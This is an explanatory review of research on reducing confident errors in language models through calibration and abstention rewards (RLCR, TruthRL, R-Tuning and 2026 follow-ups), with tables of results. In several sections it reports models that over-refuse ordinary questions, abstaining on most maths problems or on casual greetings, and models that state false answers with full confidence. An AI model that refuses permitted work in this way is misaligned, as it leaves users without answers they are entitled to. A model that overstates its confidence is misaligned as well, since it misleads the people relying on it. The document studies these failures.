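| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other tests | Calibration error, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
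| None | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| Usual reward | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| Usual reward, with a second model to judge confidence | 63.0% | 7 | 53.9% | 24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |

RLCR nearly removed the calibration error on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of the gain came from the reward rather than the written analysis. Without the analysis, RLCR's calibration error was only 9 points, whereas adding an analysis to the model with the usual reward left the error at 34. When the researchers trained on mathematics problems instead, RLCR cut the error on mathematics from 26 points to 10. The gain was smaller for the newer Qwen3-8B, whose error on HotpotQA fell from 36 points to 23.

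The results on the other tests are less impressive than the average suggests. On SimpleQA's obscure facts, the RLCR model got 12% right and was far too confident, with a calibration error of 34 points. On common-sense questions, it got 91% right and was far too cautious, with an error of 30 points. It had learned to express doubt, but its doubt didn't match the difficulty of unfamiliar questions closely enough.

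One SimpleQA question asks who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018, and the correct answer is Annick Bricaud. The model trained with the usual reward answered Laurence C. Smith and stated 100% confidence. The RLCR model answered David W. Schiedek with 25% confidence, and wrote in its analysis that Schiedek was not a well-known figure in oceanography. The RLCR model's response is more honest, but a user who reads only the name still gets a confabulation.

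### Rewarding abstention

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained models to withhold such answers. The reward is 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer, which is the confidence-target rule with the target fixed at 50%. Answering has a higher expected reward than saying "I don't know" only when the model is more likely to be right than wrong.

The training method samples several answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If abstentions receive a higher reward than wrong answers, then in a group containing only those two, the abstentions are above average and become more likely. If both receive the same reward, training does not favor abstentions over wrong answers, and the model soon stops abstaining.

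Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on one set of questions and tested it on four sets. In some tests they gave it retrieved documents. The table shows averages over the four sets.

| Documents | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| No | Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| No | TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Yes | None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
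| Yes | Right-or-wrong reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Yes | TruthRL | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

TruthRL cut wrong answers by more than half, and with documents it also raised accuracy above the untrained model's. But training for accuracy alone would have made accuracy 6 to 8 percentage points higher than TruthRL did. The loss was larger for Qwen2.5 7B without documents, where accuracy fell below even the untrained model's, from 22.7% to 18.6%.

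The effect seems to be smaller in stronger models. In Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model trained in the study, wrong answers fell from 28.6% to 21.0%, while right answers stayed at about 51%. A bigger model makes fewer errors to begin with, so the method has fewer to remove.

Small changes in the scoring can undo the benefit. When Wei and colleagues replaced the AI judge that marked answers during training with a rule-based program, the model abstained on about 96% of questions and got none right. Presumably the program rejected many correct answers because of their wording, so answering earned less reward on average than abstaining.

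Damani and colleagues also tried rewarding abstention, giving half a point for "I don't know" and nothing for a wrong answer. The model's calibration error on HotpotQA was 31 points, ten times RLCR's, because this reward teaches a model only whether its confidence is above or below one threshold. The test put the model at a disadvantage, though, because the prompt told it never to abstain. RLCR gives users a probability to act on, while a model trained with TruthRL withholds some answers for them.

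### Successors in 2026

A fixed confidence threshold doesn't suit every user, since a doctor and a quiz player would want different ones. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposed stating the threshold in each question, but training a model to follow it proved difficult. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a model trained with randomly chosen thresholds refused to answer about equally often regardless of the threshold in the prompt.

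*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) attributes models' failure to follow a stated confidence threshold to rewards of unstable size and lost training signals. Reward size is unstable because the penalty for an error is 1 point at a threshold of 50% and 99 points at 99%. The signal can be lost when training divides the rewards for each question by their spread, as TruthRL's method does. If every sampled answer is either wrong or an abstention, the division cancels the size of the penalty, and the model gets the same training signal at every threshold. The October paper's method, RLEC, keeps the rewards in a stable range and adjusts them during training. With these changes, models of several sizes learned to follow the stated threshold.

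Two other methods from October 2026 address models that abstain at the wrong times. *CalibraRL* (2026) sets the reward for "I don't know" separately for each question, based on how often the model's other answers to that question were right. It also penalizes wrong answers more heavily when the model gave them with high probability. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning with an abstention option can teach a 1.7-billion-parameter model to abstain on every training question. With the paper's method, the same model solved 21% of the problems and abstained on 58%.

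*CALIBER* (2026) has the model estimate its confidence before and after reasoning, and compares the results with RLCR's. It gave the best trade-off on a 7-billion-parameter model and was still among the best calibrated on a 30-billion-parameter one. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without severe losses, particularly in its larger models. These results suggest that the approach still works as models grow, but all the models tested are probably much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

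### The case for answers with honest doubt

In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, a position paper at the ICML machine-learning conference, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue that abstention alone can't solve the problem. They think models have become more factual mainly by learning more facts, and have improved much less at recognising what they don't know.

Calibration is different from discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A model that states the same confidence for every answer can be perfectly calibrated and have no discrimination, so it can't remove its errors by abstaining.

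Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong. Its confidence had an AUROC of 0.71, near the bottom of the 0.70 to 0.85 range they found in published work on realistic factual questions. To bring its error rate down to 5%, the model had to withhold 52% of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 it would still have to withhold about 28%, and the share falls below 5% only at 0.95 or above.

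One conjecture is that models may never separate truth from error perfectly. The evidence that this limit is low is mixed, since some probes have scored above 0.9 on small models. But probes do worse on errors that a model makes consistently, which are the errors abstention training would most need to catch.

Yona and colleagues propose that models answer even when unsure and state their doubt in words. Suppose a model is 60% confident in each of 100 answers, and 60 are right. If it abstains on all 100, it avoids 40 errors but withholds 60 right answers. If it gives them as guesses, the user gets the 60 right answers and knows to check. They compare this to a doctor who distinguishes a diagnosis from a hypothesis that still needs testing.

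The wording should match the model's "intrinsic uncertainty", the paper's term for how likely the model is to give a conflicting answer if asked again. "I'm sure" should mean that the answer would probably stay the same, which anyone can test by repeating the question. Yona and colleagues consider this match more achievable than eliminating errors, because the model has to report only its own state and not the state of the world.

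This proposal redefines hallucination as confident error, so part of the improvement comes from the new definition. Hedged errors no longer count as hallucinations, but they are still errors, and they do less harm only if the reader takes the hedge seriously. If a model makes the same error every time and states it confidently, the error counts as faithfully expressed. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes", which only more knowledge can fix.

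### Using doubt to decide when to search

Yona and colleagues argue that a model with a search tool still needs to detect its own uncertainty. Searching for every fact is slow and wasteful, but a model that doesn't detect its uncertainty will answer from memory when it should have searched, as Claude Opus 4.8 did in the *Seinfeld* tests.

The model also has to decide what to do when a web page contradicts its memory. If it recalls the fact only weakly, it should usually accept the page. If it recalls the fact strongly, it should look for a second source. If the model can't measure its own confidence, the surrounding software has to make these decisions by crude rules, such as always running a search for certain types of question.

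Tests that score only the final answer can hide bad judgement about when to search or trust a source. A model that searches for everything may score well until the search tool fails. Yona and colleagues therefore want tests to penalise unnecessary searches and misplaced trust, even when the answer is right.

### Objections to the proposal

Yona and colleagues respond to the objection that work on expressing doubt would take effort away from making models more accurate. They argue that companies already have strong reasons to make models more knowledgeable, and that the two goals support each other. Their argument is fairly convincing, because no amount of training data will cover every obscure fact.

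Others argue that models already contain a usable representation of truth and that researchers only need better ways to read it. If so, hedging would be a stopgap. The paper argues that this view assumes a single representation that works for the whole range of rare facts, which is doubtful because truth probes have generalised poorly. It still supports continuing the search for better probes.

Users may also prefer decisive answers. The paper replies that a hedge can be attached to one date or one line of code without interrupting the rest of the answer. That would make hedges less annoying, but it doesn't show that people would act on them. Someone in a hurry may copy the line of code and skip the warning. An abstention would protect that user better, because there would be no code to copy.

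### What developers report

AI companies describe their training against confabulation only in general terms. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 states that post-training aimed to align the model's behaviour with the values in Claude's constitution, which sets out how the model should behave. The card's description of training doesn't mention how Anthropic rewards abstentions or penalises errors. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes honesty and fewer hallucinations as core training objectives for that model. OpenAI credits GPT-5 with "significant advances in reducing hallucinations". None of these statements shows whether either company uses a reward like RLCR's.

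The results don't improve steadily from one model to the next. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinated markedly less than Sonnet 4.6. Opus 5 was more accurate than Opus 4.8 but invented facts slightly more often, and Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which it confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without search. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, which left its net score slightly lower.

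This fits the view that models gain knowledge faster than they gain awareness of its limits. It could also mean that Anthropic chose to have its models answer more often. The published scores can't distinguish between the two explanations, because a model can become more willing to answer without getting better or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Refusing too much

Wei and colleagues also tested an older method, R-Tuning. They asked a model each training question 256 times, replaced the reference answer with "I don't know" if the model was never right, and then fine-tuned it on the edited data. The model became cautious even on school-level mathematics problems, which weren't part of the training. It abstained on 91% of them, and its accuracy fell from 83.0% to 2.4%. With TruthRL, the same model got 84.6% right.

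Fixed labels probably explain part of the difference. A model's knowledge changes during training, so training on a label that was correct at the start may later make the model deny knowing something it can now answer, or assert something it no longer recalls reliably. TruthRL also did no better when its reward used a fixed list of questions labeled as unknown.

The internal signal for abstaining may also be too broad. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) identified a direction in models' hidden states linked to abstention on factual questions. Strengthening it made the models abstain on 88 to 98% of prompts that were subjective, ambiguous or about fast-changing facts. But it also made them withhold a normal reply to 64 to 90% of conversational openers, compared with 8 to 14% before. A Llama model responded to "Hey man, what's up?" by saying there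 was no prior conversation or context. The models were steered rather than trained, but a training method that strengthens the same signal could have the same side effect.

Even when a model abstains mostly on questions it would have got wrong, it loses some right answers. *I-CALM* (2026) used only a prompt, which offered GPT-5 mini 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. On 14,267 questions about obscure subjects, the model answered 56%, compared with 85% under a prompt that offered nothing for abstaining. Wrong answers fell from about 41% of all questions to 20%, and right answers from about 44% to 36%, so the model lost roughly one right answer for every three errors it avoided.

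### Phrases of doubt that carry no information

A model can learn to sound uncertain without tracking its errors. Yona and colleagues warn that it might learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question contains a rare name. The shortcut would look like self-knowledge in many tests, but it would fail to flag the wrong answers about familiar subjects that Cheang and colleagues studied. To rule out such a shortcut, researchers have to change the model's internal confidence and check whether its wording changes too.

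Hedging words are also imprecise. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reviews research showing that phrases such as "I think" and "probably" don't reliably match a model's certainty, and that people may misjudge the model's confidence from them. A reader may take "probably" to mean 90% when the model is right 60% of the time. Stating a number avoids that misunderstanding, though the number still has to be accurate. If a model attaches the same warning to every answer, readers have good reason to ignore it.

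### Weak transfer to new subjects

Reports conflict on whether training a model to abstain carries over to new subjects. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) trained small models to abstain on questions whose answers depend on the date, and found that the ability was difficult to transfer to other kinds of question. With reinforcement learning, even training on a harder set of these questions didn't improve results on the easier set. *Abstain-R1* (2026), by contrast, reports that its model also abstained on questions about rare facts outside its training subjects, though larger models sometimes abstained slightly more. TruthRL's results on mathematics also suggest that abstention carries over.

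The studies may disagree partly because they define success differently. A model can abstain more often on a new subject without abstaining on the right questions. RLCR's results show this kind of partial transfer. On new subjects, the model trained with RLCR was better calibrated than one trained with the usual reward, but it still often misjudged how hard those subjects were. Training on a wider range of subjects would probably help, as Damani and colleagues suggest.

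### Good calibration and outdated facts

None of these rewards teaches a model that a fact has changed since its training. The answer key determines what the model learns to be confident about. If the key was written before PyTorch deprecated `torch.lstsq`, RLCR rewards the model for giving the old call with high confidence, since that call was correct at the time.

For an answer that was right at the cutoff, what matters to the user is whether it has stayed right. Leaving aside the rare wrong answer that later becomes true, the two probabilities multiply:

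$$P(\text{right now})=P(\text{right at the cutoff})\times P(\text{unchanged since}).$$

Suppose a model correctly describes 95% of a library's functions as of its training cutoff, and 10% of them change over the next year. Only about 86% of its answers will then be right. A model that still states 95% confidence is overconfident by about nine points, even if it was perfectly calibrated when its developer tested it.

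A developer could correct average confidence by telling the model the date and training it on facts that changed after its pretraining data ended. The model might then learn that software changes quickly and that national capitals rarely change. But it still couldn't identify which functions had changed. It would assign 86% confidence to both `torch.lstsq` and a call that still works, so its confidence would be well calibrated but wouldn't discriminate between them.

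Asking the model to express its doubt faithfully doesn't help either. If it gives the same outdated function call every time, confident wording accurately reflects its lack of doubt. For facts that change often, such as function calls, prices and office-holders, the decision to search should therefore also depend on how much time has passed since the training cutoff, however confident the model is.
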